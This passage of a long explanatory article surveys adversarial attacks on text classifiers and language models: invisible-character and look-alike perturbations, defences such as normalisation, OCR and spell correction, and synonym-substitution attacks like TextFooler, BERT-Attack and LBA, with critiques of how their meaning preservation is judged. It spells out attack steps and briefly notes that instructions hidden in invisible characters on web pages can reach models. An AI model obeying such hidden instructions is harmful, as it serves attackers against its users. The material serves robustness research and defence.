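| "beautiful" to "beuatiful" | 2 | An obvious typing error |
| "The meaning of life" with 250 invisible characters | 250 | The same phrase |

An edit-distance cap of 1 would allow the false statement about the bridge and reject the harmless typing error. Li and colleagues report edit distances but concede that they can't guarantee the meaning survives.

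The rules about which letters may change help more. Pruthi and colleagues' rules leave "now" unchanged because it has only three letters, but allow "friend" to become "fiend". HotFlip's vocabulary rule would prevent that if the vocabulary included "fiend". Yet one of HotFlip's examples turns "ships" into "hips", probably because "hips" was missing from the vocabulary of the news collection. A misspelling that makes another real word is the worst case, because the reader has no sign that anything needs correcting.

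Invisible characters avoid this problem because the displayed text looks identical, so no test with people is needed to show that readers get the same meaning. This holds only for text shown on a screen according to the Unicode standard. A few fonts show a symbol for these characters, and software that reads text aloud works from the stored characters, so a blind person might hear something different.

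The guarantee is weaker for look-alikes because it depends on the font. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) shows a supposed look-alike of the digit 7 that is easy to tell from a real 7. Boucher and colleagues used a Unicode list of characters meant to look the same, but they report no test with readers.

The altered text also has to reach the recipient intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) studied only invisible characters and look-alikes because the messaging app corrupted the control character that reorders text.

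### What it costs to clean the text

The simplest defence against invisible characters is to remove them before the text reaches the model. This does little harm in English, but standard Persian spelling needs one of the characters that Boucher and colleagues used, the zero-width non-joiner, which keeps neighbouring letters from joining. Removing direction controls can also scramble a sentence that mixes Arabic and English. A better defence against reordering is to give the model the characters in the order they would appear on screen.

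Normalisation converts different encodings of the same character to one standard form. *Data interference* (2025) describes two kinds of equivalence in Unicode. Under canonical equivalence, "é" is the same whether the computer stores it as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser, and normalising with it also turns "x²" into "x2", which would ruin a formula. Neither kind of normalisation turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters in Unicode.

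A defender therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes, but applying it everywhere would corrupt Russian text. Applying it only to words that mix alphabets would avoid this but miss an English word such as "cop", which an attacker can write entirely in Cyrillic letters.

Another option is to turn the text into a picture and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so the model receives only what a person would see. When Boucher and colleagues tried this on 500 sentences for each kind of attack, it stopped every attack with invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those with look-alikes. But OCR also misread some ordinary text, which lowered the translation model's normal BLEU score by 6.2%. They tested it only on English input in one font that the OCR software had been tuned for, so the score could drop further for text in many scripts.

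Spelling correction weakens attacks that rely on misspellings. With Microsoft's spell checker, TextBugger's success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and 32.2% against Microsoft's. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the substituted words, since these are usually spelled correctly.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to guess the intended word from its letters and context, and replaced any word it couldn't recognise with "a". This restored BERT's accuracy after one edit to 75.0%. But in a second task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, it cut accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it changed correctly spelled names. Leaving unrecognised words as they were avoided this loss and protected the model almost as well, with 81.5% accuracy after two edits instead of 82.5%. A corrector trained on English would presumably do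 more damage to foreign words, dialect and slang.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent language models tolerate far more interference than the systems of 2021. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. They inserted one to three invisible characters after every visible one, so that with one insertion "the" became six tokens instead of one. These are the results on a set of school mathematics problems:

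| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

In 2021, a handful of well-placed characters was enough to ruin a translation. Zhuo and colleagues later found that DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most problems when three quarters of the characters were noise. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the tasks differ and Zhuo and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging places to put the noise.

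They also tested how much of the loss in accuracy came from breaking up words. Splitting the problems into single letters without adding anything lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but it lowered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's from 82.8% to 69.6%. For larger models, then, the extra tokens cause most of the loss. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before answering raised its accuracy with one insertion from 57.5% to 72.8%, so an attack that works when a student simply pastes in the question may fail if the student suspects it and gives the model this instruction.

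In those tests, larger models of the same family did better. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) gave 18 open models realistic typing errors in several languages and found that larger models did not always do better. This may be because a capable model can learn to ignore noise that follows a regular pattern, while ordinary typing errors have no such pattern and sometimes produce another word.

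Look-alikes still work on smaller classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a model from 2019. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes, or about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts escape detection. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and replacing 30% gave no further gain. The 2026 study of computer science problems found that popular chatbots often recognise a look-alike and restore the original letter, but it also found some look-alikes that the chatbots didn't recognise.

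Models that handle unusual characters better also face a different risk. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that some frontier models can decode instructions written entirely in invisible characters, so a web page can contain a message for the model that human readers can't see.

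## Replacing words with synonyms until the classifier fails

Synonym attacks replace a few words with correctly spelled words of similar meaning until a classifier changes its answer. Each swap changes the text's meaning, even if only slightly, so these attacks need an automatic test of whether the new version still means the same thing. All the commonly used tests can miss large changes in meaning.

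### How TextFooler works

The best-known synonym attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It is a black-box attack that needs the classifier's answer and its confidence for any text the attacker submits. Let X be a text with the correct label Y, and F_Y(X) the classifier's confidence in that label. Like TextBugger, TextFooler finds the importance of each word wᵢ by deleting it and measuring the loss of confidence:

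$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If the deletion alone changes the label, the formula also adds the gain in confidence for the new label. The attack then goes through these steps:

1. Rank the words by importance and skip function words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the most important word and list up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a collection of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The cosine similarity must be above 0.7.
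3. Keep the neighbours with the same part of speech.
4. Put each one into the text, and keep it if a sentence encoder rates the new text as similar enough.
5. Query the classifier with every version that remains. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

### One review by hand

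In this invented example, a classifier marks the review "The plot is dull and the acting is clumsy" as negative with a confidence of 0.92. Deleting "dull" lowers the confidence to 0.61, so the word's importance is 0.31. The importance of "clumsy" is 0.22, while "acting" and "plot" score 0.03 and 0.02. The attack therefore starts with "dull". We require the altered sentence to have a similarity of at least 0.80 to the original.

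| Candidate for "dull" | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| monotonous | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| bland | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| blunt | 0.72 | 0.77 | not queried |
| dullness | 0.78 | not computed | not queried |

The attack discards "dullness" because it is a noun. "Blunt" is a synonym of "dull" in the wrong sense, the one used for knives, and in this case the sentence encoder filters it out. None of the other three candidates changes the label, so the attack keeps "bland", which lowers the classifier's confidence most.

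It then tries replacements for "clumsy" in the new text:

| Candidate for "clumsy" | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| awkward | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| ungainly | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| unwieldy | 0.86 | 0.38 |

Both "ungainly" and "unwieldy" bring the confidence below 0.5 and change the label. The attack uses "ungainly" because that version is closer to the original. The classifier now labels "The plot is bland and the acting is ungainly" as positive with a confidence of 0.59, although any reader would still call it negative.

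This took 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates. Real attacks use longer lists of candidates. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries per film review, with reviews of about 20 words.

### What TextFooler achieved

On those short reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On IMDB, a collection of much longer film reviews, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. The ranking was essential. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in the short reviews but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

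They also attacked models for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their own checks, readers' labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for entailment.

In one of the errors they list, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In another, the first sentence says that a kid in a red hat is running, and the attack changed the second from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The second sentence no longer follows from the first, so a classifier should change its answer.

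The sentence encoder weakened the attack only slightly. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on the short reviews to 11.5% with the encoder and 6.2% without it. One example meant to show the encoder's value compares a film to "a south of the border melrose place". With the encoder, the attack changed "place" to "spot", and without it, to "mise". "Spot" is the better synonym, but both changes lose the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*.

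### Genetic search and BERT-Attack

TextFooler never changes a word again after replacing it, so an early choice can rule out a better combination. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had avoided this with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced. A copy's fitness is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Fitter copies are more likely to become parents, and each child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, then gets one more replacement. The best copy always survives into the next generation, and the algorithm runs for up to 20 generations.

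A child can inherit a useful replacement in the first sentence from one copy and another in the last sentence from a second copy. The genetic search succeeded on 97% of the film reviews, compared with 52% for a simpler version that only added one replacement after another. The genetic search's success rate on entailment was lower, at 70%, probably because those sentences averaged only nine words, which left less to change.

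The replacements come from a word's eight nearest neighbours, and a language model keeps the four that fit best with the surrounding words. Alzantot and colleagues report that 92.3% of volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment. When volunteers compared the original and altered texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), the average rating was 2.23, near the midpoint of 2.5.

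*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the word-vector list with suggestions from BERT itself. BERT learned language partly by filling in hidden words, so it can propose words that suit a whole sentence. The attack hides each word in turn to measure its importance, but leaves the word visible when looking for replacements. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, and seeing "cat" should steer BERT towards words closer to it.

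A replacement word can fit a sentence but change its meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good". Li and colleagues therefore removed known antonyms in sentiment tasks, but not in others. They acknowledge that some replacements were antonyms or unrelated words. In one entailment example, the meaning changed when "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies". People's accuracy on the entailment task fell from 90% on the original texts to 70% on the altered ones, so some of the attack's successes on that task had probably changed the correct answer or made it unclear. For film reviews, people's accuracy fell only from 91% to 85%.

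They compared the three attacks on a BERT classifier that was right on 90.9% of IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Accuracy afterwards | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

The genetic search ran on only 50 reviews, and the attacks had different rules about which words they could use. When Morris and colleagues gave the genetic search and TextFooler the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often. They concluded that TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser constraints.

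### Starting from a paraphrase

An attacker can also replace a whole sentence with a paraphrase that should mean the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, generated paraphrases by back-translation, translating a sentence into another language and back. They call a paraphrase that changes the model's answer a semantically equivalent adversary.

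They then looked for simple replacement rules that cause errors in many texts. A rule might turn "What is" into "What's" at the start of a question. If a model answers "What is the man holding?" correctly but fails on "What's the man holding?", the problem probably affects thousands of other questions.

Rules make it easier to check that the meaning is preserved, because a person can judge a rule once and then apply it widely. TextFooler chooses new replacements for every text, so someone would have to read each result. The rules can still fail in unusual sentences, and a translation system can lose nuance when translating in either direction. A short list of rules also gives an attacker far fewer options for any one text.

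Ribeiro and colleagues intended the rules for finding bugs. In their user studies, the rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found. Retraining the models on examples made with the rules greatly reduced these mistakes without lowering accuracy.

### Why opposites can look like synonyms

Synonym attacks rely on word vectors because a computer can compare them quickly. Software builds the vectors from large collections of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" get similar vectors, but so do "cheap" and "expensive", since both often come before "hotel" and after "very".

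*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes a way to correct word vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It pulls the vectors of synonyms together and pushes those of antonyms apart. TextFooler and the genetic search both use these corrected vectors. The correction can only be as complete as the lists, and words that are neither synonyms nor antonyms may stay close. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Replacing "riveting" with "baffling" turns praise into a complaint, even though the two words aren't opposites.

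The motorbike example shows a different problem, which is that each word has a single vector, however many meanings it has. A "ride" at the cinema therefore has the same neighbours as a ride on the road. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) address this by using BERT to compute a separate vector for each use of a word. In their example, "experienced" has neighbours like "encountered" when it is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective.

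### When one word reverses the sentence

The sentence encoder is supposed to catch what the word vectors miss. It turns each text into a vector e, and the attack compares the original S with the altered S\*:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(S, S^*) = \frac{e^{(S)}\cdot e^{(S^*)}}{\lVert e^{(S)}\rVert\,\lVert e^{(S^*)}\rVert}$$

The top multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors.

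Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the weakness. Let the first measure how much a sentence is about films, and the second how favourable it is. "This movie is so good" might be (4, 1) and "This movie is so bad" (4, −1). Each vector has a length of √17, so the similarity is

$$\frac{4\times 4 + 1\times(-1)}{\sqrt{17}\times\sqrt{17}} = \frac{15}{17} \approx 0.88$$

The sentences disagree completely about the film, but the shared topic mostly determines their similarity. A long review can make this worse. If the rest of the text raises the topic score to 20 and doesn't change the other number, the similarity rises to 399/401, or 0.995.

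In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) tested these two sentences on the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, and got a similarity of 0.90. "This movie is so tasty" scored 0.89 against "so good", so the encoder rated the insult as slightly closer to the original than the compliment. Herel and colleagues attribute this to its training. Like word vectors, the encoder learned largely by predicting text from its surroundings, and words with opposite meanings often appear in the same surroundings.

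Their alternative, the Semantics-Preserving Encoder, averages the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data such as reviews and emotions. A sentiment classifier has to separate "good" from "bad", so its vectors should separate them too. In the two-number example, halving the topic score gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the similarity falls to 0.6. The new encoder gave the real sentences a similarity of 0.63.

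Herel and colleagues tested the new encoder in TextFooler, counting an attack as a real success only if it fooled the classifier and people judged that the meaning had survived. On short film reviews, 96.4% of attacks using the old encoder fooled the classifier, but only 41.5% were real successes. With the new encoder, 89.0% fooled the classifier and 61.4% were real successes. The real success rate also rose on offensive tweets, from 20.4% to 30.7%. The new encoder is still unreliable on longer texts. On Yelp reviews, 87.4% of attacks fooled the classifier, but only 36.7% were real successes.

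The film and Yelp results probably make the new encoder look better than it is, because its training data included the Yelp collection and another set of short film reviews. The tweets are a fairer test. Learning from labels is a deeper limitation, because an encoder trained this way may be better at preserving the label than the meaning. It gave "so tasty" a similarity of 0.95 to "so good", presumably because both are praise, and it might well overlook a change from Tuesday to Thursday.

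### Small changes that add up

When a word is replaced several times, each replacement can pass a similarity test against the previous word, yet the last can still be far from the original. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If an attacker replaces a word four times and its vector turns by that angle in the same direction each time, the final vector is 103 degrees from the original, a similarity of −0.23.

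The genetic search allows this. In *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks, its settings compare each new word with the current text instead of the original. Only the limit on how many words may change uses the original.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured how far such chains can reach. They grouped together any words in a 50,000-word vocabulary that were connected by a chain of neighbours, using the corrected vectors meant to keep antonyms apart. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

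TextFooler replaces each word only once, so single words can't drift in this way, but the text as a whole might. The published pseudocode compares each new version with the partly altered text, although the written description uses the original. Under the pseudocode, ten changes could each pass the similarity test even if the final text would fail when compared with the original. An attack can avoid this by always measuring similarity to the original text.

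### A guarantee for a fixed list

Jia and colleagues wanted to prove that no combination of allowed replacements could fool a classifier. A typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ combinations, too many to check one by one, so they used interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take.

A new classifier scores each word in the earlier review of the dull plot and adds up the scores. It labels the review "negative" if the total is below zero.

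| Word | Allowed words and their scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| dull | dull −2.0, boring −2.2, bland −1.1 | −2.2 to −1.1 |
| clumsy | clumsy −1.6, awkward −0.9, ungainly −0.2 | −1.6 to −0.2 |
| all others | no replacements, total +0.5 | +0.5 |

Adding the lowest values gives −3.3, and adding the highest gives −0.8. Both totals are below zero, so we know all nine combinations are negative without testing any of them. If the list for "clumsy" also included "unpolished" with a score of +0.9, the highest total would be +0.3, and we could no longer guarantee that every combination is negative.

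The program carries such ranges through every layer of a neural network, and they tend to become wider than necessary. For example, if a value v lies between −1 and 1, v − v is always zero, but a program that treats the two copies as independent gets a range from −2 to 2. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the classifier to keep its worst possible loss low, as calculated from the ranges.

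Their best classifier for IMDB reviews was right on 75.0% of them when the genetic search attacked it. They proved that it would be right on 74.2% under every allowed combination of synonyms. An ordinary classifier of the same design was right on 7.9% under the same attack. The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

Larger models needed other methods. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges become too wide to be useful for a model as deep as BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) also describes certificates that work regardless of a model's internal structure.

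All of these guarantees depend on the list of allowed substitutions. Jia and colleagues allowed each word's eight nearest neighbours, measured from the original text, and let the attacker replace each word only once. This prevents drift through repeated replacements, but the proof doesn't cover a ninth neighbour, an added word or a misspelling. A longer list makes the guarantee sound stronger, but it may also require the classifier to give the same answer to texts that mean different things. If the list allowed "sappy" in place of "romantic", for example, the classifier would have to ignore a change that a reader would notice.

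### The same constraints in 2026

Many commercial services return a label without a confidence score, so TextFooler's ranking doesn't work on them. Deleting one word usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker learns almost nothing about how much that word mattered. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that works with labels alone and needs few queries.

The attack first replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, even if the result reads badly, and then restores some of the original words. Next, it repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym. It scores each proposal before deciding whether to query the classifier with it, favouring higher-quality text and positions that have often produced the wrong label in earlier queries. It sometimes tests a lower-scoring proposal, so it can revisit earlier choices,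 as the genetic search could.

The search is new, but most of the constraints would have been familiar in 2020. The attack draws on sets of synonyms and filters the starting replacements by part of speech. Its quality score combines four measures:

- how many fewer words differ from the original than in the starting version (50%)
- similarity according to the Universal Sentence Encoder (25%)
- whether the proposal adds grammatical errors (15%)
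- how predictable the text is to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 (10%)

Half the score therefore depends on how many words change, regardless of how the changes affect the meaning. Changing only "good" to "bad" would score well on that measure, and the similarity measure comes from the same encoder that gave those two sentences a score of 0.90.

With a limit of 50 queries, the attack succeeded against BERT on 90.7% of short film reviews and changed 14.0% of the words. The best competing method that also used only labels changed 21.6%. Against a version of GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 71.7% of such reviews and changed 19.8% of the words. Ten volunteers read reviews that the attack had altered against BERT under a higher query limit. They gave the correct sentiment for 90.6% of the long reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones. Guo and colleagues don't report how the volunteers did on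 the unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many of those mistakes the attack caused.

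## What people say when asked whether the meaning survived

In Guo and colleagues' 2026 test, volunteers read the altered reviews and judged only whether each one was positive or negative. This is a common way to check a synonym attack, but it can't show whether the text kept its meaning. Researchers who asked people about the meaning directly got much less favourable answers than the attacks' inventors had reported.

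### "Similar" and "same meaning"

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's content, its grammar and the label people would give it. Morris and colleagues looked through TextFooler's output and found many texts where this wasn't true. One review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and it changed "hardly" to "just". In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals".

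Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had missed changes in meaning because researchers had asked people how "similar" the two texts were. A reader could rightly call "The court upheld the ban" and "The court overturned the ban" similar, since they have the same subject and nearly the same words, but would say no if asked whether the change preserves the meaning. For this reason, Morris and colleagues warn that the ready-made similarity form offered by Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers pay people for small tasks, favours synonym attacks.

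Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts side by side in random order, with the differences highlighted. They asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack should average at least 4 ("agree").

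When people rated whether the meaning survived, TextFooler averaged 3.28, above "not sure", and the genetic attack averaged 2.70, below it. The genetic attack's examples all came from IMDB, where TextFooler averaged 3.41. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler did better because it also checks each sentence with an encoder.

They also tested whether the texts looked suspicious. They mixed short film reviews with versions that TextFooler had altered, and asked people whether each was real or computer-altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This figure covers both kinds of text:

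| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judgements of original reviews | 814 | 186 |
| 1,000 judgements of altered reviews | 430 | 570 |

The judges therefore caught 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly accused 19% of the originals.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a program that tests text against thousands of rules. It found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people seldom make, such as "i can't compares friday after next to them".

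### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted, and used people's ratings to set its limits:

1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers by the cosine similarity of the two word vectors and chose 0.9 as the minimum. The version of TextFooler they tested had required only 0.5, so two vectors could be 60 degrees apart instead of 26.
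2. With the word limit at 0.9, they generated altered texts at five minimum values for the similarity of whole sentences, from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 examples per value. At 0.98, they agreed on average that the meaning had survived.
3. They rejected any replacement that made LanguageTool report a new error.

The 0.98 limit applies to a sentence encoder built from BERT and may not suit the Universal Sentence Encoder that TextFooler uses. When Herel and colleagues ran TFAdjusted with the Universal Sentence Encoder, it succeeded on only 0.3% of short film reviews, although they were also attacking a different classifier.

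With the new limits, the attack on BERT mostly stopped working:

| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
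| MNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The Yelp texts averaged 3.94, still just below the bar of 4. People also found the new texts harder to spot, telling real short reviews from altered ones with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2%.

TFAdjusted's examples were also slightly better training data than TextFooler's. Starting from 9,595 short reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it a little. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that such training helps. Because results varied widely between training runs, Morris and colleagues think Jin's team may have trained a single model that happened to improve.

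### Which limit stopped the attack

To find out which constraint mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time and measured the attack's success again:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word limit did the most to stop the attack. Without the word limit, the sentence limit of 0.98 was least effective on the longest texts, probably because changing one word barely changes the vector of a long review. Nobody rated the texts from these tests, so the table doesn't show which constraint best preserves meaning.

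Looser limits also explain TextFooler's published lead over the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on short reviews. With TextFooler's loose limits, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0%. With the strict limits, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. Changing the limits therefore changed the success rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search. TextFooler's search is faster, though. Under the loose limits, it needed 77 queries per text, while the genetic search needed about 3,200.

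### Rating one swapped word at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people about single word replacements, because they thought people skim when comparing two long texts that differ in a few words. They took 100 word pairs from each of four attacks on BERT and another 100 with some surrounding text, 11 words in all. People rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the replacement preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

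| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, words in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms. Its ratings fell sharply when people saw the context, because a word's usual synonym may not work in a particular sentence. BAE, like BERT-Attack, uses words predicted by BERT. It had the worst ratings even though it requires a high sentence similarity of 0.936.

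Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many whole texts would pass if every replacement in them had to be acceptable:

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^{\,i}$$

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and v is the share of acceptable replacements. With TextFooler's v of 0.24, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two changes 5.8%, and a text with three 1.4%. In a larger batch of TextFooler's examples, only 11% of the news texts and 26% of the Yelp reviews differed from the original by one or two words. Overall, an estimated 4% or so of TextFooler's texts and 1% of BAE's are valid, which is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of these attacks don't preserve the meaning.

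Nobody rated those whole texts, and the formula treats replacements as independent. If good replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts will pass than the formula predicts. At the extreme, 24% of the texts would contain only good replacements and the rest none, so 24% would pass instead of 4%. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too high, because people are probably stricter when they see several changes at once.

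Much of TextFooler's success also comes from comparing each new version with the previous one instead of the original. When Hauser and colleagues changed it to always compare with the original, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered the rate further, to 7.5% on news articles and 11.1% on Yelp reviews.

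The replacements were often rare words, which may help explain why they fool BERT. In the news collection, the typical word TextFooler removed appeared 736 times in the training data, and its typical replacement appeared 18 times. Hauser and colleagues therefore trained BERT on texts with random replacements, then had it classify eight randomly altered copies of each text and combined the results. Together, these steps cut TextFooler's success rate below 5%. But they applied the second step to examples the attack had already finished, so an attacker who could query the complete system might do better.

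### How many synonyms are synonyms

PWWS gets low ratings because it combines the synonyms that WordNet lists separately for each sense of a word, so it can pick one that fits the wrong sense. In "I highly recommend it", the synonym "commend" fits, but "urge" belongs to another sense, as in recommending that someone stay at home.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often replacement words are synonyms in context, without using human raters. They took 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news articles, used software to identify the sense of each original word, and checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Only 20.2% were, while 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in a different tense.

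Attacks that use word vectors or BERT had even fewer synonyms to choose from. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the corrected word vectors that TextFooler uses, on average 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and about 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the same word.

A dictionary is a strict test, however. "Films" doesn't count as a synonym for "film", yet changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" leaves the advice the same. The software may also have picked the wrong sense of some words. The 20.2% is therefore probably lower than the share of replacements that a reader would accept, though Hauser and colleagues' human ratings of PWWS were no more favorable.

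Chiang and Lee also found that TFAdjusted can let through the wrong form of a word. Different forms of one word tend to have closer word vectors than true synonyms do, so requiring a higher minimum similarity favours changes such as "recommend" to "recommends". The grammar check should reject these when they don't fit, but it often doesn't. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form. LanguageTool detected an average of 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's published rate of grammatical errors is zero only because Morris and colleagues measured it with the same program that had filtered the texts.

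### The human filter behind AdvGLUE

Researchers can use human judgement to discard bad adversarial texts before testing models on them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* to build AdvGLUE, a harder version of a standard set of language tests called GLUE. They collected texts from 14 methods, including TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Software first filtered the texts from attacks that change words or sentence structure. Five workers, who had each scored at least 85% in a training round, then labelled each text that passed. A text was kept only if at least four of the five gave it the original's label.

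About 90% of the successful attacks didn't make it into the collection. The paper's abstract attributes this to texts that changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the annotators never saw most of the discarded texts. An automatic filter had already removed any text that failed to fool all three of the models used to build the attacks, and any word-level attack that changed more than 15% of the words.

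Out of 100 successful attacks, the automatic filter removes 60 to 80. If 30 remain, disagreement among the annotators eliminates 9 to 12 of them (30% to 40%). Another 6 to 9 (20% to 30% of the 30) go because the annotators agreed on a different label, which leaves 9 to 15. People therefore rejected 50% to 70% of the texts they saw, which is a poor result for the attacks but less than 90%.

Misspellings confused people less than synonyms did. Before the filtering, raters' agreement on sentiment, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 for TextBugger's texts, which contain misspellings, and 0.20 for TextFooler's, which contain synonyms. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

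The texts that survived were still effective. ELECTRA, a language model that wasn't used to build the attacks, scored 93.2 on GLUE, 41.7 on AdvGLUE, and 43.1 on the part of AdvGLUE made with TextFooler. ELECTRA is long out of date, and the texts were selected because they fooled similar models, so its score is a poor guide to how often an attack would work on a new text. But it does show that some synonym attacks fool a model while most readers still give the right label.

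### Label, meaning and suspicion measured separately

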